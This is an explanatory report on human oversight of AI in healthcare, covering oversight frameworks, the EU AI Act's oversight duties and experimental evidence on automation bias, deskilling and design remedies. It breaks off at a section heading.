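# Human-in-the-loop governance of AI in healthcare and AI development: design, data and organisational safeguards beyond the override

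## What does it mean to keep people in and over the loop of an AI system?

Human oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hospitals use AI to read scans and predict which patients will get worse, health insurers use it to process requests for treatment, and software companies use it to write code and build further AI systems. Most of these settings have a reviewer, a person who signs off on the output, such as a radiologist who signs a report, an insurer's doctor who signs a refusal, or an engineer who approves a change.

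Early AI policy relied heavily on human reviewers. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) traces the history from the ethics guidelines of 2016 to 2020, which called for human review of consequential decisions but did not specify what reviewers needed to know or when they should step in. In healthcare, oversight at first meant that a clinician looked at the AI's recommendation and could, in theory, override it.

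An override means rejecting, replacing or reversing an AI output, or stopping the system. It gives people real but limited control, because it works only if someone notices that the output is wrong, which reviewers often fail to do. Rejecting one output also does not change the system for the next case. The alternative is to design the tool, its records and the organisation around it so that people can both judge single outputs and govern the system as a whole.

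### In, on and over the loop

The "loop" is the cycle from an AI output to an action and back to the next output. A person is in the loop if they decide on each output or action before it takes effect. A person is on the loop if they watch a running system and step in only when needed. People are over the loop if they govern the system as a whole by deciding where staff may use it, monitoring its aggregate results, and changing, restricting or stopping it.

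A radiology department can have people in, on and over the loop at the same time. A radiologist who reads every flagged scan before the report goes out is in the loop. A colleague who lets the software reorder the queue of scans, and intervenes only when the order looks odd, is on the loop. A committee that reviews a month of flags and decides that the tool should not be used on children is over the loop.

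The literature uses these words inconsistently. An expert group of the European Commission set out three terms in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and the law firm Kramer Levin summarises them as different degrees of oversight. "Human in the loop" is the capability to intervene in every decision cycle. That is weaker than a duty to decide each case, since a person may have the capability and rarely use it. "Human on the loop" covers intervening during design and monitoring the system while it runs. "Human in command" is the ability to oversee the system's overall activity and to decide whether, when and how to use it, which comes close to being over the loop.

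Later authors have used these labels differently. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) describes human in command as accountability at the level of governance, with people holding ultimate authority over a system's objectives. In its worked example, however, an AI system predicts safety risks in a clinical trial and a researcher approves, modifies or rejects the system's recommendations, which puts the researcher in the loop. The paper reserves "on the loop" for low-risk systems, such as software that processes reports of non-serious side effects by itself and passes the difficult ones to a person.

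Sharma and colleagues define "human in the loop" most broadly, as active human participation at many points in a system's life, from design and validation to deployment and monitoring. Under this definition, a board that sets rules for a whole class of software is also "in the loop". A hospital that promises a human in the loop might therefore mean that a doctor checks every scan, or that a committee meets occasionally. Sharma and colleagues also write of clinicians "in and over the loop", but they don't define "over".

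### One brain scan, three layers of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that relies much less on the distinction between "in" and "over" the loop. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The paper defines human oversight as a deliberate activity intended to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

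Under this definition, somebody has to assign the job of oversight, so a doctor who happens to spot a mistake is not an oversight arrangement. Oversight must also reduce harm, which a person's presence alone does not prove. Gaube and colleagues describe three ways people might reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. People can take over when the system fails. They can detect its errors and decide whether to override it. Or they can rely on it when it is right and correct it when it is wrong, well enough that person and machine together do better than either alone.

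The framework has two main parts. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they follow. The oversight layer contains the job of overseeing, the people who do it, their tools, and the time, authority and reporting lines that their organisation gives them. The layers separate roles rather than individuals, so one radiologist can use the AI system and oversee it in the same minute.

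Gaube and colleagues further divide the oversight layer into three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight deals with patterns across many cases, with remedies such as retraining the model or changing how staff work. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. Each level follows the same steps: monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, then monitor again to see what the intervention did.

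Their fullest medical example is a tool that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CT scans. The tool flags a suspect scan, moves it up the radiologist's worklist, marks the suspicious region and gives a probability score. It can also draft wording for the report.

| Oversight | Who | What they see | What they can change | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | One patient's images, earlier scans and clinical details; the tool's flag, score and marked region | That patient's report, the order of cases, the call to the stroke team or neurosurgeon | Continuously, while reading |
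| Systemic | Senior radiologists, clinical safety and quality teams, system designers | Alert rates, clusters of disagreement, incident reports, processing and reporting times | The model, the interface, staff training, the patient groups on which the tool runs, or whether it runs at all | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates |
| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | Audit findings, reports of harm, negligence claims, signs of use outside the approved purpose | They can order retraining, restrict use, impose sanctions or withdraw certification | Periodic audits, and after serious incidents |

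Suppose the tool flags a calcification as fresh blood. A calcification is a harmless deposit that shows up bright on CT, and Gaube and colleagues list calcifications among the features that can confuse such a tool. The radiologist checks the earlier scan, sees that the spot is old, ignores the flag and corrects the draft report. This takes very little time and keeps the patient safe, but the tool will make the same mistake on the next calcification, and the radiologist has no power to retrain it.

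Now suppose that the disagreements begin to cluster on scans from one machine after a change in its settings. Each radiologist sees only a few of the disagreements and may not notice the pattern, but a clinical safety officer can see it on a dashboard. The radiology governance committee can then limit the tool to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions, inform the hospital's digital team and report the fault to the vendor. This process takes days or weeks, which is far too slow to help the patient being scanned. Compliance officers and regulators usually act later still, but they have powers that a hospital lacks, such as withdrawing the product's certification.

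This problem is called drift, a change in a system's performance over time because patients, practice, data or the model have changed. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, can reveal it. For example, a hypothetical tool catches 90 percent of bleeds and wrongly flags 10 percent of scans without one. In an emergency department where 100 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, it raises 90 correct alerts and 90 false ones, so its positive predictive value is 50 percent. In a clinic where only 20 of every 1,000 scans show a bleed, the same unchanged software raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so its positive predictive value is about 16 percent.

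The radiologists in that clinic would probably start to pay less attention to the flags because most flags need no action, a problem known as alert fatigue. The opposite danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. Gaube and colleagues list both among the risks of real-time oversight, along with time pressure and uncertainty about when a radiologist should step in.

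A missed bleed is harder to deal with than a false alarm. The tool raises no flag, so the radiologist has no alert to reject. The scan stays where it was in the queue, and the radiologist may read it later and with less suspicion. The radiologist might see much the same thing if the images never reached the AI server, another failure on Gaube and colleagues' list. To find misses, somebody has to compare the tool's output with the final diagnoses over many patients, which is a task for the systemic layer.

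The framework also helps identify why oversight fails. For monitoring, Gaube and colleagues ask whether the relevant information is available, whether overseers can pick it out, and whether they interpret it correctly. For intervention, they ask whether the overseer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether the action is feasible given its cost and the time left. Oversight can fail on one of these conditions alone, as when a safety officer spots drift but has no authority to suspend the tool.

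Gaube and colleagues propose a framework, but they did not measure whether any hospital or employer that used its template had fewer errors. They filled in the template for four domains (hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis) and report that this exposed gaps. In the hiring case, for instance, two overseers might each leave responsibility to the other. They also define compliance oversight as monitoring "in real-time", but their head CT example relies on periodic audits and incident reports.

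### More than an override button

Sharma and colleagues argue that governance in hospitals comes from a combination of design, data and organisational mechanisms rather than a single "override" button, and that this combination keeps clinicians both in and over the loop.

A design mechanism is a feature of the tool or workflow that shapes what people see, when they see it and what they must do. Examples for the head CT tool are the marked region beside the original image and a quick way to record disagreement. A data mechanism collects and analyses records of how the system and its reviewers perform over many cases, such as a dashboard that tracks positive predictive value for each hospital unit. An organisational mechanism assigns roles, time, authority, training or reporting duties so that people can act on what they find, as with the committee that can suspend the tool.

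The mechanisms depend on one another. If recording a disagreement in the interface is tedious, radiologists will skip it and the dashboard will lack its most useful signal. If the dashboard works but no one is assigned to read it, the committee will learn nothing from it. And the committee can only choose remedies that someone has built into the product. This is a good argument from how the parts connect, but it is not evidence of how much safety the combination adds.

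Sharma and colleagues find the same pattern in companies that develop AI. These companies use approval gates, which a model, change or action cannot pass until a named person or body agrees. A team might need approval to move a model from "shadow" running, where its outputs affect nobody, to live use. It might need separate approval to let a script repair faults automatically, or to extend a model to a new product. Companies also keep earlier versions so that they can return to one if the new version causes problems. This rollback reverses a change to the system, whereas an ordinary override reverses one output.

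The pattern is hardest to maintain with AI agents, which use tools to carry out a series of actions rather than give a single answer. An agent may have edited files and run programs before anyone has looked at its first step. Gaube and colleagues focus mainly on real-time oversight, but concede that it may not be feasible for systems made of several interacting agents. Developers may need to build limits into such systems before deployment.

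The central claim about combined mechanisms still rests mostly on argument. It comes from a narrative review by Sharma and colleagues, posted in February 2026 without peer review. They selected policy documents and studies that they judged authoritative, but did not attempt an exhaustive search or score the quality of what they found. They do not compare hospitals that have combined safeguards with hospitals that have only an override. They write that many health systems are building monitoring for drift, but two of the four references are to guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which is evidence of what a regulator wants and not of what hospitals do. They also acknowledge that measures of oversight's effectiveness are still immature.

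Some of the references also look wrong. The body of the paper says that FUTURE-AI, a guideline for AI in healthcare, stands for fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. The guideline's title in the reference list instead has "transparent" for "traceability" and "understandable" for "usability". The list also skips several numbers. The paper is a useful overview of which rules and guidelines exist, but the documents themselves are a safer source for what they require.

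Sharma and colleagues summarise the human oversight article of the European Union's AI Act as a requirement that people can disregard, override or reverse outputs and can interrupt the system. The article does require this, but it also requires much more.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides detailed duties for "high-risk" AI systems between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it. For the head CT tool, the provider is the vendor and the deployer is the hospital.

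Article 14 is mainly about the provider. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able:

- (a) to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
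- (b) to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- (c) to interpret the output correctly;
- (d) to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in its operation or stop it safely, with a "stop" button or something similar.

Override is item (d) and stopping is item (e). The other three concern what a person needs to know before either power is of much use. A vendor that supplied the head CT tool with a stop button but no account of the scans on which it tends to fail would struggle to meet (a).

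For most systems, Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to step in. It does not require a person in the loop for every decision, although people often describe it that way. The oversight measures must match the risk, the setting and how autonomously the system works. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

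In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out that the Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. They argue that this focus does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and they expect the awareness requirement to be difficult to enforce. Their objection seems right for the head CT tool. A warning in the manual may make a radiologist aware that people over-rely on such tools, but the hospital decides how many scans that radiologist must read in a night shift.

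According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers such as hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, and if they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months in most cases.

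These duties extend beyond individual outputs. In Gaube and colleagues' terms, the power to reverse an output is real-time oversight, monitoring and suspension are systemic oversight, and reports to the authorities contribute to the compliance layer. Article 26 does not specify how much support is enough. It sets no minimum time per case or maximum caseload, and it expressly preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A hospital could assign oversight to a well-trained radiologist who has full authority to override the system but no time to think. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether this counts as "necessary support".

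They will not reach it soon, because in July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, leaves the wording of the requirement for competence, training, authority and support unchanged. For stand-alone high-risk systems, which the law firm Cooley says include uses in credit and insurance, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

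For AI in medical devices the date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A proposal during the negotiations would have moved the EU's medical device laws to a different section of the Act's annex, but the law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the final compromise left them where they were. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, explains that the Act's requirements apply to these products directly, whereas the move would have transferred them into the safety requirements of device law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market. A hospital that buys the head CT tool today therefore cannot yet rely on Article 14 to make the vendor supply any of the five abilities, and has to ask for them in the contract.

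## Why is the power to override an AI system not enough?

A hospital with a contractual right to stop an AI system still needs someone who can use that right well. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen address this need in a 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. As Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises it, human judgement protects patients only if the reviewer knows the system, has time to assess its outputs, has the authority to challenge them, and has a practical way to intervene.

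To correct a false flag on a head CT scan, a radiologist needs knowledge, time, authority and the practical ability to intervene. The radiologist must know that calcifications can cause false flags, have a few minutes to open the patient's earlier scan, and be able to contradict the tool without getting into trouble. Rejecting the flag must also correct the report and the queue. An override button provides the practical ability to intervene but does almost nothing for the other three conditions.

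*Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* names nearly the same four conditions, with "cognitive space" in place of time. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* adds that an institution should specify who reviews an output, when, and how they record the review. It argues that without these details, a human checkpoint may satisfy procedure but leave the AI's influence largely unchanged.

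### How the four conditions combine

A reviewer has to meet all four conditions on the same error, so the chances multiply. Suppose that a reviewer notices 60 percent of a tool's errors and has time to follow up 80 percent of those. The reviewer then dares to object in 80 percent of the cases that remain, and the control works 95 percent of the time. The share of errors that the reviewer stops is:

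0.60 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.36

The numbers are invented, but they help to show where an improvement would do the most good.

| Scenario | Notices | Has time | Objects | Control works | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 80% | 80% | 95% | 36% |
| Perfect button | 60% | 80% | 80% | 100% | 38% |
| Always enough time | 60% | 100% | 80% | 95% | 46% |
| Better noticing | 90% | 80% | 80% | 95% | 55% |

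Making the override button perfectly reliable raises the share of errors corrected by only two percentage points, because the button was already the most reliable part of the process. Helping the reviewer notice more errors raises it by 18 points. If the reviewer notices only 60 percent of errors, no amount of time, authority or engineering can raise the share corrected above 60 percent.

The calculation is too simple in some respects. A reviewer in a hurry, whether a radiologist on a night shift or a programmer approving an AI agent's twentieth request, probably also notices fewer errors, so a shortage of time lowers two of the numbers at once. The calculation also ignores the errors that the reviewer adds. Suppose the tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and the reviewer stops 18 of the 50. If the reviewer also mistakenly replaces 2 percent of the 950 correct outputs with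 wrong ones, that creates 19 new errors, and the hospital ends up with 51 errors, one more than if nobody had checked.

An override's value therefore depends heavily on whether people can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Researchers have tested this ability in several experiments, with mostly discouraging results.

### Can doctors tell when the AI is wrong?

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) regards a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In that study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

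When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3 to 24.8 percent among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Every participant was free to ignore the suggestions, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong.

The study shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often this happens in a clinic. It used no real AI system, no patient depended on the answers, and Sánchez points out that real tools make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. The problem may not be specific to AI. In a 2021 experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

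A missing alert can mislead people too. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) in which ten breast-screening readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71 percent without the AI and 39 percent with it. As with a missed bleed on a head CT scan, the readers had no alert to override. The study was small and, by design, included an unusually high number of AI errors, so Sánchez treats the result as a signal rather than a firm estimate.

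### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

The mammography experiments mixed errors into otherwise sound advice. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) instead tested an AI that kept getting worse while people used it. This resembles drift, but compressed into one sitting.

The researchers asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system. Half of the recordings in each block of ten were abnormal. Participants saw a picture of each recording and could replay the sound as often as they liked. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations to make it less reliable from block to block. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different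 recording, as an extra clue that something had gone badly wrong.

| Block | AI's accuracy | AI's errors in 10 recordings | Participants' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm | 81% |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities | Better than the AI, worse than unaided |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities | 58% |

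In the first block, the AI was right nine times out of ten and participants scored 81 percent, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation. In the later blocks, they corrected some of the AI's errors but still did worse than people who classified the same recordings without help. The failing AI lowered their accuracy even though they could reject everything it recommended.

In the last block, there were only two possible answers and the AI always gave the wrong one, so participants could be right only by rejecting its recommendation. They did this 58 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. In the laboratory, they had no patients waiting and no superior to contradict, and the computer accepted every answer. They had the time, authority and means to override the AI, but still let about four in ten errors through.

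Schlicker and colleagues also tested a possible remedy, which psychologists call cognitive forcing. Half of the participants, chosen at random, classified each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise their answer. The other half saw the recommendation first. The idea is that people who have already committed to a judgement will treat the AI's output as a second opinion.

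Having participants judge each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation did not remedy the problem. In the last block, those who judged first scored 52 percent, against 65 percent for those who saw the recommendation first. The judge-first group's initial, unaided answers were about as accurate as in the first block, so the recordings had not become harder for them. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. However, the two groups did not differ significantly over the whole experiment, so the cautious conclusion is that judging first did not help here. Other interface designs, or the same one in other tasks, may do better.

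Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants reported without being prompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 reported a decline. The other 30 had just worked through ten wrong recommendations in a row, but either did not notice the decline or did not report it.

Among participants who judged first, confidence in their unaided answers fell before their trust in the system did, although those answers had not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96 percent accuracy led people to question their own judgement instead of the AI's. If they are right, the accuracy figure that a vendor supplies to inform reviewers might make them worse at catching a malfunction.

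The study describes its participants as physicians, but 18 of the 48 were final-year medical students and only 11 were experienced doctors. Few worked in cardiology. The results did not differ by experience, but a study this small could easily miss a difference. The AI's performance also declined quickly and always in the same order, and the mismatched pictures make it impossible to say exactly what caused the low scores in the last block. A cardiologist with the patient in the room would have more information, but real drift is usually subtler than a fall from 90 percent to zero, and clinics are busier than a quiet room with headphones.

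### Training and the loss of skill

Training is an obvious response to these findings, and the AI Act requires it for the people whom deployers assign to oversight. Qazi, Ali and colleagues set out the protocol for a randomised trial of AI-trained doctors in *Trust or Verify?* (2025) and reported the results in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had already completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

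Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, but did not have to. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Blinded assessors then graded each doctor's diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps.

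Doctors with unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the unaltered group and 76.1 percent in the flawed group. Since only half of the cases in the flawed group contained an error, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants chose to consult the chatbot.

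ChatGPT-4o is now an old system, but this matters little because the researchers planted the errors themselves. A more important weakness, which Sánchez identifies, is that every participant had taken the course. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to wrong advice, but it can't show how much worse they would have done without the training. A hospital would be wrong to treat a training certificate as proof of effective oversight, or to cancel the training because of this trial.

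Knowledge can also fade. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, which are bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help while it is on by marking suspicious spots on the video. In a randomised trial of 685 patients by Repici and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 54.8 percent of patients when they used the software and 40.4 percent when they did not.

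Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who are used to working with AI perform without it. They counted only colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland. The endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 procedures in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 percent of 648 procedures in the three months afterwards. For every 1,000 patients, that would mean doctors found adenomas in about 60 fewer people.

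If the software caused this decline, the case for relying on an override is weaker, because doctors who have become worse at finding adenomas are less able to check the software against their own judgement. Switching the software off also does not restore the standard of care from before it was introduced. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore makes it a condition of meaningful oversight that the clinician can carry on safely when the system is unavailable.

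But the study can't establish that the software caused the decline. Nobody randomised the centres or the patients, so the two groups of patients may have differed. The centres might, for example, have started using the software on the patients most likely to have adenomas, which would have left fewer adenomas to find in the procedures done without it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences, and the association remained. Even so, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and three months is too short to show whether any loss lasts.

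Sánchez, who searched the literature in July and August 2026, calls this the only direct evidence on lost skill. That overlooks a prospective trial published in June by a team in Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) examined both learning and deskilling in doctors with different levels of experience. The distinction matters because software that points out adenomas might teach beginners to see them but allow experts to stop looking. The Polish figures alone can't separate these effects, since all 19 endoscopists were experienced.

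### Responsibility without control

None of these studies tests authority, because their participants risked little by disagreeing with the AI. *Clinician in the loop*, a *BMJ* essay (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), begins with a case in which disagreeing is risky. An endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

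If the doctor accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy, but a doctor who overrides it has to document and justify the decision and reassure the patient. If the tool then turns out to be right, the patient's cancer treatment has been delayed and the doctor may be liable. Even a doctor who is fairly sure that the tool is wrong therefore has reasons to go along with it, and a one-click override does not remove them.

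Accepting the output does not necessarily protect a doctor from liability either. Sánchez notes that a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. In a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites, the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England had received its first claims in which AI was a possible factor.

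Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that the "clinician in the loop" approach shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. These recommendations assume that doctors who are already short of time and attention can care for patients and reliably catch the errors of complex software. The assumption is especially doubtful for general-purpose chatbots in primary care, which are often unregulated, so a doctor may have no official account of where they fail.

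*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* similarly argues that under the AI Act, the clinician has to answer for overseeing the system, although the clinician, and often the hospital, cannot independently verify the instructions that come with the system.

The argument about incentives is convincing, but the experiments do not show that doctors recognise a wrong output and accept it anyway because they fear the consequences of objecting. They show only that doctors fail to recognise wrong outputs. The 80 percent for daring to object in the worked example could be far too high or too low, and a hospital would have to ask its own staff to find out.

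Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues broaden the criticism in *Who's really in the loop?*, a 2026 viewpoint in *The Lancet* summarised by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) for the global health network HIFA. They argue that human review of AI in healthcare offers more symbolic reassurance than protection. Their reasons are that AI can amplify existing inequities on an enormous scale, that a single, supposedly neutral reviewer tends to miss harms to people in several disadvantaged groups, and that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly. They add that in many poorer countries, a shortage of clinicians makes constant human review unrealistic and possibly dangerous.

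Better reviewers would not be enough to catch errors that mainly affect disadvantaged groups. If a tool misses disease more often in older women from an ethnic minority, each doctor probably sees too few of these women to recognise the pattern, just as no single radiologist could see that the disagreements came from one CT machine. In the worked example, noticing is a skill that a reviewer can improve, but for errors of this kind, the reviewer may never see the information that would reveal them.

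Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating the AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools. Moving liability would directly address the endocrinologist's dilemma. Treating the AI as one voice looks less promising on its own, because the participants in the heart-sound experiment who formed their own view first were doing something similar and still deferred to the AI too often.

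The legal scholar Nicholson Price would go further and rely less on clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports his view that current oversight relies too heavily on individual doctors to review each recommendation and use it safely. This fits the evidence on how well clinicians notice AI errors, but doctors still need the power to reject a recommendation.

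### Why people still need an override

The multiplication also shows why an override is necessary. If the chance that the control works is zero, the reviewer stops no errors, however well the other three conditions are met. In the worked example, the override stops 36 of every 100 errors. That is a poor result for a final safeguard, but each of those 36 errors might have harmed a patient, and monitoring is too slow to replace the override.

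The heart-sound experiment also supports this. Human involvement made the results worse while the AI was working well, but in the last block no answers would have been right without it. Since a hospital can't always know in advance when its system will fail, it has good reason to keep the override even for a tool that usually outperforms its staff.

Patients may also want a human decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In a survey by the World Endoscopy Organization, cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3 percent of patients considered oversight of the AI by an endoscopist necessary. A survey can't show that this oversight catches errors, but patients may reasonably want someone who can explain a decision, reconsider it and answer for it. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to request reconsideration and obtain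 a remedy if a decision causes avoidable harm, but a reviewer can offer neither without the power to change the outcome.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, already provides a version of this right. It covers significant decisions based solely on automated processing and, where it allows them, generally entitles the person affected to human intervention. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* argues that in medicine this intervention should probably come at the end, when a person can confirm or change the automated decision. If a human decision-maker takes part earlier, the decision is no longer based solely on automation and the article does not apply. A hospital that has a doctor genuinely decide on every output may therefore remove its patients' claim under Article 22 to a separate human review.

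*Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI* argues that patients should also be able to decline AI where law and clinical practice allow it, and that this right means little without a reasonable alternative. A patient who declines the software in a colonoscopy needs a doctor who can still find adenomas without it.

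## How can design help a clinician notice a wrong output?

A designer can help a clinician notice errors by changing when the clinician sees the AI's answer, adding a warning or an explanation to it, adjusting alert thresholds to reduce false alerts, or providing a form that makes disagreement easy to record. Researchers have tested timing, warnings and explanations in randomised trials. The arguments for the other two are based mostly on arithmetic and observation.

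### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

With cognitive forcing, clinicians judge a case before they see the AI's answer. If the two differ, at least one is wrong or incomplete, which gives the clinician a reason to look again. A clinician who sees the AI's answer first may never form a separate view to compare it with.

Much of the optimism about cognitive forcing rests on evidence from outside medicine. Buçinca and colleagues tested it on online workers who were trying to make meals healthier. Karraz and Shahin (2026) cite this experiment in *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, as showing that forcing makes clinicians less over-reliant without reducing accuracy. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first did not help the physicians.

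*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the AI give its opinion first with having the doctor answer first. The 70 participants were US doctors, nearly all in internal medicine. They worked through up to six written cases with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's and comment on the differences. The doctors in the group that answered first wrote down their answers, and these unaided answers also served as the baseline.

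The unaided answers scored 75 percent. Doctors who judged first and then consulted the AI scored 82 percent, and those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85 percent. This difference was not significant, and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. However, the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percent.

This is weaker evidence against cognitive forcing than it seems. The AI alone scored 87 percent and the researchers planted no errors in its advice, so doctors usually did better by moving towards it. Forcing is supposed to help when the AI is wrong, and an average score is a poor measure of performance in those cases.

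In the trial, doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the same chat as the case, and the AI often repeated them despite instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48 percent of the doctor-first cases, compared with 3 percent of the AI-first cases. A doctor could easily mistake this repetition for independent agreement. Software could prevent the problem by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has produced its own.

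Clinicians can also improve a diagnosis by abandoning their first judgement. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear, saw the AI's diagnosis and could then revise their own. Across 1,300 assessments, they corrected 384 initial errors and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. They disagreed with the AI 499 times and switched to its answer in 395 of those cases. They were right in 96 percent of the cases where they switched, but in only 32 percent of those where they rejected its answer. With an AI this accurate, a design that only made clinicians less willing to change their minds would have done harm. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer first, so it can't show whether committing to a diagnosis beforehand helped.

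Karraz and Shahin conclude that cognitive forcing offers no protection against "AI omission trust", the tendency to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine. In their example, a chest X-ray tool misses 5 percent of lung nodules, and a radiologist has to record an independent view before seeing what the tool has flagged. If the tool flags nothing, this forcing step doesn't begin, and the radiologist may look less carefully.

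Their conclusion is too strong, because it holds only if a flag triggers the forcing step. A department could have radiologists record a view of every X-ray before revealing whether the tool had flagged it. But this would take more time and would conflict with using such tools to prioritise scans. The head CT tool moves suspect scans up the worklist, so radiologists can already infer roughly what the AI found from a scan's place in the queue.

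### A traffic light for the AI's advice

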